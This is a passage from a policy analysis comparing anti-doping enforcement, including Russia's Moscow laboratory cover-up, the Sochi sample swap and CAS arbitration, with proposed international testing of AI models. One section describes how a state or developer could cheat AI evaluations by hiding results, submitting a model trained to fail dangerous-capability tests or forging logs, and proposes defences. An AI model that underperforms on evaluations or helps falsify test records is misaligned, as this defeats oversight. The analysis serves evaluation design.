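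The deadlines are much shorter than in sport because leading labs release a new model about every two months. A six-month case would often end after the developer had replaced the model twice. Thirty days is short for a disputed result, so the panel could extend the restriction once, for another 30 days, while the institutes run a larger test. If the evidence were still inconclusive, the restriction would lapse. For the most dangerous skills, governments might prefer to keep the restriction in place, but they should choose the rule before anybody has a result.

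The duty to give reasons would probably be the easiest rule to accept, because it reveals little about how a model works. Simultaneous notice would be harder to accept, and the temporary restriction hardest. If Kimi K3 had exceeded an agreed limit on 23 July, the restriction could have delayed the release of its weights by almost four weeks, from 27 July to 22 August. Moonshot would have faced that delay because of a finding by two foreign governments, one of them a rival. Z.ai's voluntary two-week delay suggests that developers can tolerate a short wait, but they will want strong protection against false alarms. One option is to require a tester from the developer's own country to take part in any test that could trigger a restriction. That tester could record its disagreement but couldn't block the finding.

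## How did Russia defeat the anti-doping system, and could a state do the same to AI testing?

Rules for handling a worrying result help only if the tester reports it. Between late 2011 and August 2015, Russian officials hid hundreds of positive drug tests at a WADA-accredited laboratory. They also had sealed sample bottles opened and the urine swapped. In 2019, WADA received altered data from the same laboratory. Russia disputes important parts of this account.

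A German television documentary made the first allegations public in December 2014. Its sources included Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency (RUSADA), and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, who had secretly recorded athletes and coaches. WADA set up a commission, and *The Independent Commission Report #1* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2015) found widespread doping in Russian athletics and severe problems at the Moscow laboratory. In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had moved to the United States, told the New York Times about cheating at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA then appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor and member of the first commission, who had 57 days to investigate.

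### How positive tests disappeared

*The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how the Moscow laboratory hid positive tests. When the first analysis of an A sample looked positive, staff stopped work and sent the bottle number, date and sport to a go-between at the sports ministry or one of its agencies. The laboratory didn't know whose sample it was, so RUSADA supplied the name from its collection forms. The deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, then replied with one of two orders. "Quarantine" meant that the laboratory should finish the analysis normally. "Save" meant that it should stop, report the sample to WADA's central database as negative and change its own records to match.

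McLaren counted 643 suspicious first results that went through this system, including 139 from athletics and 117 from weightlifting. He found the ministry's orders for 577 of them. More than half were "save" orders for Russian athletes, while 88% of the foreign athletes got "quarantine". He calls 643 a minimum because he couldn't get full access to Russian records. But the figure counts suspicious results, and a full analysis might have cleared some of the athletes.

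Several controls should have prevented this. The laboratory was accredited, and code numbers hid the athletes' names. The code numbers failed because RUSADA was working with the ministry. The laboratory was independent on paper, but its staff told the 2015 commission that their instructions came directly from the ministry. They said that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, visited regularly, and that Rodchenkov had to brief him every week on the "mood of WADA". Witnesses told McLaren that staff who refused to take part would have lost their jobs.

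From January 2012, WADA required laboratories to enter every result in its central database, which later helped investigators. Stepanova says that she competed while doping in February 2011 and February 2012, and that both times she texted her sample number to the team doctor so that he could protect her. The 2011 sample isn't in the database, but the 2012 sample is there as a negative. The rule didn't stop the cheating, but the laboratory now had to enter a false result instead of reporting nothing. McLaren could compare those false entries with the emails ordering them.

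### The bottles at Sochi

This method wouldn't work at the Sochi Olympics because there were foreign scientists in the laboratory. Officials had to swap the urine before anyone analysed it, which meant opening the B bottle without visibly damaging its cap.

*The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how Russia's doping system adapted after interventions by WADA. In September 2012, WADA asked the Moscow laboratory to send 67 stored samples to the laboratory in Lausanne. Rodchenkov exchanged or tampered with ten athletes' A samples but couldn't yet open their B bottles. By February 2013, the FSB had worked out how to remove the caps, and it tested swapping samples at the World University Games in Kazan that July.

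According to Rodchenkov, the exchange at Sochi worked like this:

1. Months earlier, selected athletes supplied clean urine, which the FSB later stored in a freezer next to the Sochi laboratory.
2. After competing, the athlete gave a sample in the normal way, photographed the bottle number and sent it to an official.
3. Around midnight, a member of staff passed the A and B bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area.
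4. An FSB officer, whose pass identified him as a building contractor's employee, took the B bottle away and brought it back open within about two hours.
5. Rodchenkov's team poured in the athlete's clean urine, after adding table salt or water so that its density matched the figure on the collection form.
6. The bottles went back through the hole, and the day shift analysed them in the morning.

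No Russian athlete tested positive at Sochi. The custody records looked right because the athletes had filled and sealed the bottles themselves. The seals failed because the damage was invisible to the untrained eye. Foreign observers weren't normally in the laboratory at night, and Rodchenkov says the FSB followed one of WADA's observers so it could warn the team if he came back.

Still, the foreigners' presence made the cheating harder. In Moscow an official needed only to send an order, while in Sochi the state needed a hole in a wall, a bank of frozen urine and a team that could open the sample bottles, and the scheme left physical evidence.

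### Scratches, salt and DNA

After the Games, the Sochi samples went to Lausanne, where Russian officials couldn't easily get at them. Samples stored in Moscow were less safe. On 9 December 2014, WADA told Rodchenkov to keep them all for its inspectors, but by his own admission he destroyed 1,417 before the inspectors arrived eight days later. McLaren's first report repeats that figure in one place but gives about 8,000 in another.

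That still left samples from the previous three months, including 37 that Rodchenkov knew to be a problem. He says the FSB opened the bottles overnight. His staff had no time to get clean urine from the right athletes, so they used whatever clean urine they could find. WADA's inspectors then took the samples to Lausanne, and McLaren later had experts examine some of them along with samples from Sochi.

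| Test | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks inside caps | 11 suspect B bottles from Sochi | Marks in all 11 |
| Marks inside caps | 13 B bottles from Moscow, late 2014 | Marks in 12 |
| Salt | A samples matching 44 B bottles from Sochi | 6 had more salt, and 2 less, than a healthy person's urine can contain |
| DNA | 19 A samples from protected athletes at Sochi | No mismatches |
| DNA | Women's ice hockey samples from Sochi | Male DNA in two players' samples |
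| DNA | 26 samples from Moscow, late 2014 | Mismatches or other inconsistencies in 10 |

The marks are weaker evidence than they look. All 11 Sochi bottles were already under suspicion, so they don't show how often similar marks appear on untouched caps. The Moscow set was better evidence because it included one bottle that Rodchenkov said nobody had opened. The expert, who didn't know which bottle that was, found marks on every bottle except that one. But somebody choosing one of the 13 bottles at random would have had about an 8% chance of picking the right one.

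The salt and DNA results make the case much stronger, and they fit the details of Rodchenkov's story. The DNA matched when athletes had stored their own urine in advance, and often didn't when staff had to improvise. His team had prepared for the routine check of density, which the collection form recorded, but not for a test of salt. Their adjustments to the density left impossible salt levels in some samples.

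The evidence has some gaps. No witness saw the FSB open a bottle, its exact method is unknown, and the investigators didn't find Rodchenkov's fingerprints or DNA on the B bottles. McLaren's second report says that more than 1,000 athletes were involved or benefited, but its list of identifiable athletes contains 695 Russians and 19 foreigners. McLaren left the sports federations to decide whether the evidence proved a violation by any individual athlete.

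WADA suspended the laboratory on 10 November 2015 and revoked its accreditation on 15 April 2016 (WADA, 2016). By then, officials had been hiding positive results there for about four years.

### The altered database

Russian investigators had sealed the laboratory's stored samples, and McLaren couldn't get its computer records either. But in October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database for January 2012 to August 2015. The copy contained suspicious results that the laboratory had never reported, so WADA insisted on seeing the original.

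In September 2018, WADA readmitted RUSADA on condition that WADA received authentic data by the end of the year. WADA's team went to Moscow in December but couldn't agree on the terms of access. It finally copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019 (CAS, 2020).

According to WADA (2019), the official database matched the whistleblower's copy in many respects, but someone had removed hundreds of suspicious results and deleted or altered the measurements behind them. Some of the changes were made in 2016 or 2017, and others in the weeks before WADA's visit. Whoever made them had back-dated files to make the data look untouched since 2015, then deleted the commands used to do it.

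After 25 November 2018, somebody also added messages to the database in which laboratory staff seemed to discuss extorting money from athletes. WADA (2021) argues that the messages were meant to frame Rodchenkov and present the whole affair as his private business. Evidence against another staff member, who was by then a witness for Russia, disappeared.

Russia had plenty of time to alter the laboratory's data. On 21 July 2016, three days after McLaren's first report, Russian investigators removed three hard drives from the laboratory, and a vast number of files disappeared over the next four days (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2019). The last changes were made on 16 January 2019, when WADA's team was already in the building (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2021). WADA had required authentic data but didn't get it, because the suspect kept the only official copy for years and knew when the inspectors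 were coming.

The tampering partly worked even though WADA detected it. Inside the Games reported that it had damaged the cases against nearly half of the 298 athletes whose samples WADA had found most suspicious. The second copy proved that somebody had altered the records, but it didn't contain all the missing measurements.

### What Russia disputes

Vitaly Mutko, then sports minister, denied wrongdoing to the 2015 commission, according to Firstpost. Russia has since blamed Rodchenkov, with some basis, as the commission found that he had asked for and accepted money to hide positive tests. Stepanova said she had paid 30,000 roubles in 2010 to have one hidden. But McLaren concluded in 2016 that the laboratory's staff were not acting on their own for money.

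Rodchenkov may well have taken bribes while also working for the state. A private racket wouldn't explain why a deputy minister decided which athletes to save, or why the security service opened sample bottles. The physical evidence is a much better reason to believe Rodchenkov than his risk of deportation from the United States if he lied, which partly persuaded McLaren. That risk is a weak reason because a man who needs American protection may also want to tell investigators what they hope to hear.

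TASS notes that the Russian authorities also deny altering the database. RUSADA (2021) argues that the laboratory's system was still in daily use, that it routinely changed and deleted files, and that WADA never told staff to stop using it. RUSADA also questions the whistleblower's copy. It says that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, found no trace of this copy on the Moscow servers, and that two former employees had logged in from the United States more than 350 times. WADA refused to give RUSADA the files underlying the copy, saying it had promised its source confidentiality.

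Routine use could explain some missing files, but hardly the false dates and invented messages. Even RUSADA's chief at the time, Yuri Ganus, thought the changes were too significant to be accidental, according to Sport Resolutions' *Russian Anti-Doping boss says data from a Moscow laboratory has been manipulated*. CAS ruled against RUSADA in December 2020. But RUSADA's complaint about the copy is reasonable in principle, because it is hard to answer evidence you can't examine. If WADA had received regular copies signed by the laboratory from the start, nobody would have needed to rely on a secret source.

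Accreditation, seals and observers all failed to reveal the scheme. Insiders exposed it with the help of evidence that Russia didn't control. Neither the insiders nor the evidence would have been enough alone. Rodchenkov had obstructed the 2015 commission, so his account wasn't very credible without the bottles. The Sochi bottles had been in Lausanne for about two years before he gave anybody a reason to look inside the caps.

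### Three attacks on AI testing

A state could try the same three things in AI testing: hide a result, submit a different model or alter the logs. This, too, is an inference from sport.

It would be easier for a state to hide an AI test result than a doping result. Moscow needed RUSADA to match a bottle number to an athlete, but an AI institute usually knows whose model it is testing. The institute may not need to lie either, because no international register lists every AI test. It can say nothing, and its government can classify the report. Open-weight models are the exception, because a foreign institute can download the same model and find the danger itself.

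Outsiders have so far observed much milder conduct in AI testing. The White House has reportedly asked the American institute for informal reports, and the institute has recently published no model tests, but neither shows that anyone has hidden a dangerous result. The idea that a government might order its institute to call a dangerous model safe is conjecture, but it isn't far-fetched given what happened in Moscow.

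Submitting a different model would also take less work than swapping urine samples. A developer could train a second version to fail at cyberattacks and behave normally otherwise, then load that version for the test. Nobody would need to store frozen urine or pass bottles through a hole in the wall, and swapping a file would not leave physical marks like the scratches on the sample bottles. Meta did something similar on the LMArena leaderboard, but not entirely in secret, and no state was involved. A secret, state-directed swap is again conjecture.

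Published hashes make this attack much harder with open weights. For closed models, the salt at Sochi suggests another defence. A cheat will match whatever it expects the tester to compare, such as well-known benchmark scores, so the tester should also record many other things during the test, such as the model's mistakes on obscure questions. The tester should decide only afterwards which of these to compare with the public service. A very similar substitute might still pass.

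If the evaluator held the only copy of the logs, altering them would be about as easy as it was in Moscow. It could even be easier, because a language model can write thousands of plausible fake records. Publishing a hash of each log as soon as a run ends would expose later changes, and the Moscow laboratory had no similar safeguard. The known problems with AI logs are incomplete searches, such as Anthropic's first search of its cyber tests, rather than forgeries.

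### Keeping the home country out

In June 2026, a WADA working group recommended that a host country's anti-doping agency have no part in planning tests at major events, choosing which athletes to test or managing results. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) adds that the agency would stay out of certain aspects of sample collection. An independent body would do this work, as already happens at the Olympics. The host's agency could still help with logistics, education and contacts with the police.

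This recommendation would have made Russia's task harder, but it wouldn't have stopped the sample swap at Sochi. The athletes themselves passed on their bottle numbers, and the swap took place in the laboratory, whose work isn't among the functions Xinhua lists. The recommendation also covers only major events, whereas the Moscow laboratory hid positive results all year round.

AI testing has no equivalent of a two-week sporting event, so a similar rule would have to apply permanently. The developer's government could provide a secure building and check that inspectors don't steal the weights. It would not be allowed to choose the models, the tasks or the test date, or to decide whether to report a finding. Its institute could run the tests alongside a foreign one, as long as each sent its score directly to a neutral office.

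That office should also keep a register of tests. Each institute would enter a test before starting it, giving the model's hash and the planned number of runs, and would have to enter an outcome by a fixed date. An institute that wanted to hide a danger would have to leave a visible gap or record a false result, as Moscow did after 2012. The register wouldn't catch tests that an institute never entered, so a government could still test a model privately first and register a test only if the result was harmless.

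### What observers should watch

Observers at Sochi were in the laboratory building, but not when the cheating took place. An observer at an AI test could also miss cheating by watching a room while it happens on a server elsewhere. It would be more useful to let the observer choose some of the tasks at the last moment and take away a signed record of the answers.

Observers also need unannounced access at all hours. The FSB's alleged surveillance at Sochi shows that a host can work around a predictable visitor. A state could watch AI inspectors too, so they should vary their routine, and colleagues abroad should receive their records immediately. If the connection fails, the test should stop until the connection works again.

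Observers can't guarantee an honest test, but they can make cheating more complicated, as they did in Sochi. A state that can't just order a false result may have to prepare a substitute model and involve more people, which increases the chance that someone makes a mistake or reveals the scheme.

### Copies held abroad from the start

The Moscow case suggests that records should leave the country as soon as a test produces them, before anyone knows there will be a dispute. After every run, the evaluator's computer would send a hash of the log to the neutral office and the other government, and an encrypted copy of the full log to the office. If the hash revealed a later change, the encrypted copy would show what the original contained. WADA had no such copy of much of the Moscow laboratory's raw data.

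Logs can contain methods of attack, so governments will worry about storing them abroad. As with a stored model, the key could be split three ways, here among the two governments and the office. Any two parts should be enough to open a log, because a stolen log would reveal some dangerous information but not the whole model. If the evaluator's government could veto access, the copy would be of little use when it was needed most.

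A perfect copy of a log doesn't help if the evaluator falsified the log. An inspector could check a random sample by giving a stored copy of the model the recorded conversation and calculating how likely the model was to write each recorded answer. If an evaluator invented 60 logs out of several thousand and the inspector checked 5% of them all, the chance that the sample would include none of the invented logs would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. This check works only if the model would have been unlikely to write the invented answers. It also wouldn't catch an evaluator that ran the test twice and submitted only the harmless logs, so the register should state the number of runs in advance.

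The countries also need a rule for missing records. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries may treat a refusal to cooperate with nuclear inspections as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. The same should apply to an AI evaluator that loses its logs just before an inspection. An honest institute may occasionally lose logs to a computer failure, but it could then use the copy held abroad.

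### Whistleblowers

The Russian whistleblower Stepanov first approached WADA in 2010, almost five years before the public heard his story. McLaren met witnesses who refused to speak because they feared retaliation, and the FSB told some laboratory staff not to cooperate with the 2015 commission. A protected channel for AI staff would have to act on reports faster and shield staff better from retaliation.

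Some laws now protect AI whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague, and the largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

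These laws were not written for a dispute between rival states. California's law would not protect an engineer in the state who told Beijing about a swapped model, and the engineer might face prosecution for revealing trade secrets. The law also covers developers' employees but not the staff of a government institute. American federal employees have separate protection, but it doesn't allow them to publish classified information, so a government could silence its evaluators by classifying their results.

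A cross-border agreement could fill part of this gap. Each country would promise not to punish anybody who told the neutral office about a hidden result, a substitute model or a false log. Reports would stay confidential and couldn't include model weights or attack methods. Baker and colleagues also favour narrow, non-public whistleblowing. They think such programmes are relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

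Loyalty may be a bigger obstacle to whistleblowing in AI than in sport. Engineers who think they are protecting their country from a dangerous rival may keep quiet even if they dislike what they see. A government's promise to protect whistleblowers means little if that government is the one cheating. Rodchenkov spoke publicly only after he had reached the United States. The office might need to help a whistleblower leave the country, but this would be highly contentious for a neutral body, and few governments would agree to it in advance.

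Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Interviewing everyone on the project would be less dangerous for employees, since nobody would stand out. The interviews could still fail if officials rehearsed answers with the staff or sat in the room.

Any system that takes whistleblowers seriously will attract false accusations. A rival could pay an employee to invent a story, or a dismissed engineer could invent one for revenge. The office should treat a report as a reason to open the stored logs or retest the model, and make no finding until the evidence supports it.

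### Intelligence as a check

Governments will spy on each other's AI companies whether or not an agreement mentions it. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence gathering has the advantage of not needing the other side's cooperation. It is also one of the few ways to catch a developer that withholds its best model from testing.

Intelligence is much less useful for persuading anyone else. A government that accuses a rival usually can't reveal its source, so the accused can make the same complaint that RUSADA made about the whistleblower's database. Third countries would be right to be cautious, since spies can be wrong and governments can exaggerate what their spies report. The best use of a secret tip is to choose which log inspectors open or which model they retest. An agreement could give each side a few such inspections a year without requiring it to explain its choices, and the other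 side could examine any evidence the inspectors found.

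## Who settles a dispute over a result?

Stored logs and retests provide evidence, but rivals can still disagree about what it proves. In sport, they take such disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), even when their countries are at war. In July 2026, Ukraine's Olympic committee appealed to CAS against the lifting of the Russian committee's suspension (La Télé, *Ukraine : appel au TAS contre la réintégration des athlètes russes*, 2026). In October, CAS rejected a Russian case against World Curling (The Curling News, *Russia Loses Court of Arbitration Curling Case*, 2026). On 30 October, CAS announced that Russia had won a case against the International Ice Hockey Federation, which must readmit Russian teams because it had too little evidence for its security concerns (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2026). AI testing has no tribunal that rivals use in this way.

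### How CAS works

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) is a private tribunal in Lausanne, which the International Olympic Committee founded in 1984. No treaty created it, so its authority depends on consent. Sports bodies that adopt the World Anti-Doping Code agree to send international doping appeals to CAS, and athletes accept this when they register to compete. Athletes who refuse can't compete internationally, so their consent is only partly voluntary.

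Three arbitrators normally hear an appeal at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Each side names one from CAS's list, and the president of CAS's appeals division picks the third, who chairs the panel. The International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS) compiles the list and rules on objections to particular arbitrators. Sports bodies appoint most of ICAS's members, who then choose the rest.

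When the World Anti-Doping Agency takes a national agency to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) for breaking the rules, each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose the chair from a special list. CAS doesn't disclose how it compiles that list. In the 2020 case against Russia's agency, RUSADA, the panel held that this secrecy didn't make the arbitrators on the list biased (CAS). That may be right in law, but a government asked to accept a chair from such a list as neutral will want to know how the list was compiled.

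The CAS panel hears the whole case afresh. It can take new evidence and doesn't have to defer to the earlier decision, so a sympathetic national tribunal doesn't have the final say on the facts. WADA can appeal even if everyone involved in the first hearing accepts the result. If an agency fails to decide a case by a reasonable deadline that WADA sets, WADA can go to CAS as though the agency had cleared the athlete. AI testing would need a similar rule, because a government could otherwise protect a developer by never deciding the case.

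The only regular appeal from CAS is to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, and must normally be filed within 30 days. Its judges can annul an award if CAS formed the panel improperly, lacked jurisdiction, ruled on something nobody had asked for, left a claim undecided, treated the parties unequally, denied them a hearing, or reached a result incompatible with public policy. They don't reconsider whether the athlete doped. According to ICAS (2025), parties appeal about 6% of CAS decisions to the court.

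### Rules of proof

An anti-doping organisation must prove a violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". The version of the Code that applies until the end of 2026 sets this standard above a balance of probabilities (more likely than not) and below proof beyond reasonable doubt, without giving a number. The panel must also consider how serious the allegation is. When the athlete has to prove something, a balance of probabilities is enough.

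The panel must presume that an accredited laboratory analysed and stored the sample according to WADA's standard. To rebut this, the athlete has to show that the laboratory departed from the standard and that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause it. A wrong date on a form would rarely help an athlete, but evidence that the sample was stored in a warm room might. In 1995, before the Code existed, a British appeal panel cleared the runner Diane Modahl after scientists showed that bacteria in badly stored urine could have raised her testosterone reading.

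Under the present Code, a panel also presumes that methods and decision limits approved by WADA are scientifically valid. An athlete can still challenge them but must tell WADA first, and WADA can join the case to defend them. WADA added this presumption after the international skiing federation lost its case against Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier who had tested positive for growth hormone. In 2013 a CAS panel thought there were many signs that he had taken the drug, but it cleared him because the federation hadn't shown that the test's decision limits were reliable.

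With these presumptions, panels don't each have to re-examine basic chemistry. They are fair only if somebody checks the laboratories and the methods. They also wouldn't have helped anyone who suspected the Moscow laboratory of hiding positives, since it was accredited at the time.

### Two decisions on Russia

After the sample-swapping at the Sochi Olympics, the IOC punished dozens of Russian athletes. Panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) heard 39 of their appeals together in January 2018. Doping.nl's *CAS 2017_A_5379 Alexander Legkov vs IOC* records the athletes' argument that the IOC had taken a "broad brush approach" instead of proving each case. The panels cleared 28 of the athletes and restored their Sochi results. They upheld the violations of the other 11 but reduced their lifetime Olympic bans to a ban from the 2018 Winter Games only.

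The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) distinguished between proving that officials had run a sample-swapping scheme and proving that an athlete had taken part in it. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had to prove that the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov had taken part personally and knowingly. His samples contained his own DNA and more salt than a human body can produce, and he had no plausible explanation. The panel concluded that he had supplied clean urine in advance. The IOC had only circumstantial evidence against the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov, and the panel found it too weak.

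Sports Integrity Initiative's *Legkov & Zubkov* (2018) argued that a system designed to punish athletes is badly equipped to deal with institutional corruption. The argument has some merit, since a state that destroys evidence about individual athletes makes them harder to convict. But the alternative is to ban people because of their nationality. Better records eventually did more than a lower standard of proof could have. By April 2026, anti-doping bodies had used data recovered from the Moscow laboratory to impose 302 sanctions on 291 athletes, according to Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker's *The Anti-Doping Dilemma*.

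The 2020 case concerned an institution, and its rules were much harsher. WADA had to show only on a balance of probabilities that RUSADA had broken its obligations. RUSADA argued that it wasn't responsible for any changes to the Moscow laboratory's data. The panel replied that RUSADA had a duty to get authentic data to WADA, whoever had interfered with it (CAS). Otherwise an agency could avoid responsibility by blaming another part of its own government. The panel called the changes "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen", according to Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'*.

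The panel nevertheless cut the four-year penalty that WADA wanted to two years. Firstpost reported that it cited proportionality and the need to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes. A proportionate penalty must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary and be justified by the general interest. Russians could compete as neutrals, with limited use of their colours and the name "Russia". The fine was at most $100,000, according to Doping.nl's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*. That seems very little for the loss of evidence in so many cases.

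### Sun Yang and Kamila Valieva

In September 2018 three officials visited the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang at home to collect blood and urine. He gave blood, then objected that two of the officials lacked proper credentials. A security guard broke the container around the blood samples with a hammer while Sun held up his phone for light. The international swimming federation accepted his objection and cleared him. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years in February 2020, double the normal four because he had an earlier violation.

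In May 2020 an article revealed that the panel's chair, the Italian judge Franco Frattini, had posted offensive tweets about Chinese people. According to White's *Sun Yang*, the tweets concerned a dog meat festival and referred to "yellow faces". The Swiss Federal Tribunal annulled the award that December in *CAS 2019/A/6148 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Sun Yang* (2020). Reasonable doubt about Frattini's impartiality was enough, so the judges didn't need to find that prejudice had changed the outcome. The normal appeal deadline had passed, but they allowed a late challenge if a party couldn't have discovered the problem earlier with reasonable care.

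A new panel, without the chair whom Chinese readers had good reason to distrust, heard the case in 2021 and again found a violation. It banned Sun for four years and three months. A revised rule on repeat violations let the panel add the length of his first ban, three months, to the standard four-year ban instead of doubling the four years.

Sun had asked for the first hearing to be public, and CAS broadcast it live, but the translation was so poor that CAS later asked for a written transcript with his testimony translated in full (China Daily (2020)). A dispute between American and Chinese AI evaluators would need interpreters who knew both languages and the technical vocabulary.

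Kamila Valieva's case shows how much damage a delay can do. The Russian figure skater, then 15, gave a doping sample on 25 December 2021. The Stockholm laboratory, short of staff because of Covid, reported the banned drug trimetazidine 44 days later, during the Beijing Olympics. RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, suspended her on 8 February 2022, and its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension the next day. WADA, the IOC and the skating federation appealed to a temporary panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport at the Games, which heard the case overnight and let her skate. The panel gave the late notification as one reason, because it wasn't her fault and had hurt her ability to defend herself. The panel also thought missing the Olympics would cause her irreparable harm.

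That panel decided only whether she could compete in the meantime. The Russian committee later found that she had committed a violation but bore no fault. WADA, the skating federation and RUSADA itself appealed to CAS. Valieva said her grandfather had prepared a strawberry dessert on a board where he crushed his heart pills, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2024) found no concrete evidence for this. She therefore couldn't prove that the violation was unintentional, and on 29 January 2024 the court banned her for four years from the date of the test.

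The final decision in Valieva's case took 25 months. The 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for the same drug and also blamed contamination, but their case never went to a tribunal, where they would have had to prove it. A hearing might still have cleared them, because the evidence of contamination at their hotel was stronger than Valieva's evidence, but it would have tested both explanations under the same rules.

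### Challenges to CAS

Athletes have challenged CAS mainly because they have no real choice about using it. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, received a two-year ban in 2009 because of her blood values, without a positive drug test. CAS upheld the ban and refused her a public hearing. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that she should have had one. By five votes to two, it rejected her argument that CAS lacked independence, although it accepted that sports bodies had real influence over how CAS chose its arbitrators. In 2022 Germany's Constitutional Court revived her claim for damages because CAS had refused her a public hearing. CAS now normally grants one in disciplinary cases if the athlete asks.

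The South African runner Caster Semenya challenged rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) rejected her case, despite serious concerns about how the rules would work, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the award. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found, by 15 votes to two, that the Swiss review had been too limited. The court's *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025) explains that a reviewing court must examine a case with particular rigour when a sports body imposes arbitration and fundamental rights are at stake. The judges didn't decide whether the testosterone rules were discriminatory.

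Three weeks later the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a football finance dispute. FIFA had punished the Belgian club RFC Seraing for selling a company part of the economic rights in its players. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the punishment, and Belgian courts thought they were bound by those decisions. The court's *Football* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring that courts in EU countries be able to check CAS awards in depth against the fundamental rules of EU law and grant temporary relief. The judges distinguished CAS arbitration from commercial arbitration, in which companies can freely give up some of their rights (Mondaq). Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling invites courts to interfere at new points and could disrupt the system of review.

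ICAS replied, correctly, that the judges had limited the new review to EU public policy and had accepted sports arbitration as legitimate. CAS remains the main tribunal for international doping cases, and most of its awards will probably stand. But courts in 27 countries can now examine some awards that previously only the Swiss court could review, and they may disagree with one another.

The same objection would apply to an AI tribunal if governments forced developers to use it. A developer that could lose a large market because of a ruling should have a public hearing where secrecy allows, and a review by judges who didn't hear the case.

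### What would an AI dispute be about?

The model's identity should usually be the easiest point to settle. If both sides signed a custody record before the test, a technical expert can compare the hashes in an hour. Without such a record, the panel has to decide whether similar answers came from the same weights, and it may never be sure.

A dispute over method is about whether the test measured what the testers claimed. The Veerpalu case suggests that a panel could believe a model is dangerous and still reject a badly justified decision limit. For most AI tests, it would be premature for tribunals to presume that the testers were right, as CAS does. The presumption should apply only when outsiders have validated the method and the evaluators have passed proficiency tests in it. Otherwise, the testers should have to prove their case.

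People can accept the scores and still disagree about what they mean. A model might complete an attack in a simulated network with no human defenders, and its developer might argue that the same attack would fail against a real company. Peter Bol's EPO test caused a similar argument over how to read an image. Repeating the test doesn't help much with this kind of disagreement, but consulting experts from several countries might.

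Disclosure is the fourth likely subject of dispute. The developer may want to see the secret tasks, the testers may want logs that the developer considers confidential, or a government may want to withhold the whole finding. RUSADA raised this kind of dispute when it complained that it couldn't examine the files behind the whistleblower's database.

The standard of proof should not simply copy sport's. At CAS, a more serious allegation needs stronger evidence. That makes sense for an accusation that a developer swapped its model, and proof that a government runs such a scheme shouldn't convict every developer in the country. But if the question is whether to hold back a dangerous model, a more serious danger is a reason to act on weaker evidence. Suppose that p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D is the cost of holding back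 a harmless one. Holding the model back is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as p > D / (D + H). If a wrong release would do four times as much harm as a wrong delay, the panel should hold the model back whenever p is above 20%. A panel that had to be comfortably satisfied would let many such models through.

### Four possible forums

Kalkar and colleagues propose two bodies for disputes under an American system of verifiers. A binding "arbitration authority" would settle disputes about access. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and the authority would choose between the two. Challenges to technical findings would go to a panel of verifiers that had no part in the original evaluation. The administrator of the common evaluation fund would choose the panel and pay it from a reserve. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the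 record.

This division is sensible because a lawyer is better placed to rule on confidentiality and an engineer on a faulty marking program. Each body would see only the parts of the report relevant to its case. But the proposal relies on a domestic authority that can remove a verifier's licence, and neither the United States nor China would give the other that power. The rest of this comparison is an inference from how forums outside AI work.

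In commercial arbitration, the developer and the tester would agree in their contract to accept a private tribunal's ruling. Hearings can be confidential, and the parties can choose technically qualified arbitrators. Courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce foreign arbitration rulings under the 1958 New York Convention. Courts rarely reopen the facts. In September 2026, a New York judge declined to overturn the tennis player Tara Moore's arbitration loss to the Women's Tennis Association over a doping ban (Law360's *Tennis Pro Tara Moore Loses Bid To Nix WTA Doping Ban*). Arbitration would suit disputes over fees, leaked weights or a tester's right to publish. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because the contract doesn't bind governments and a court can refuse to enforce a ruling that conflicts with its country's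 public policy.

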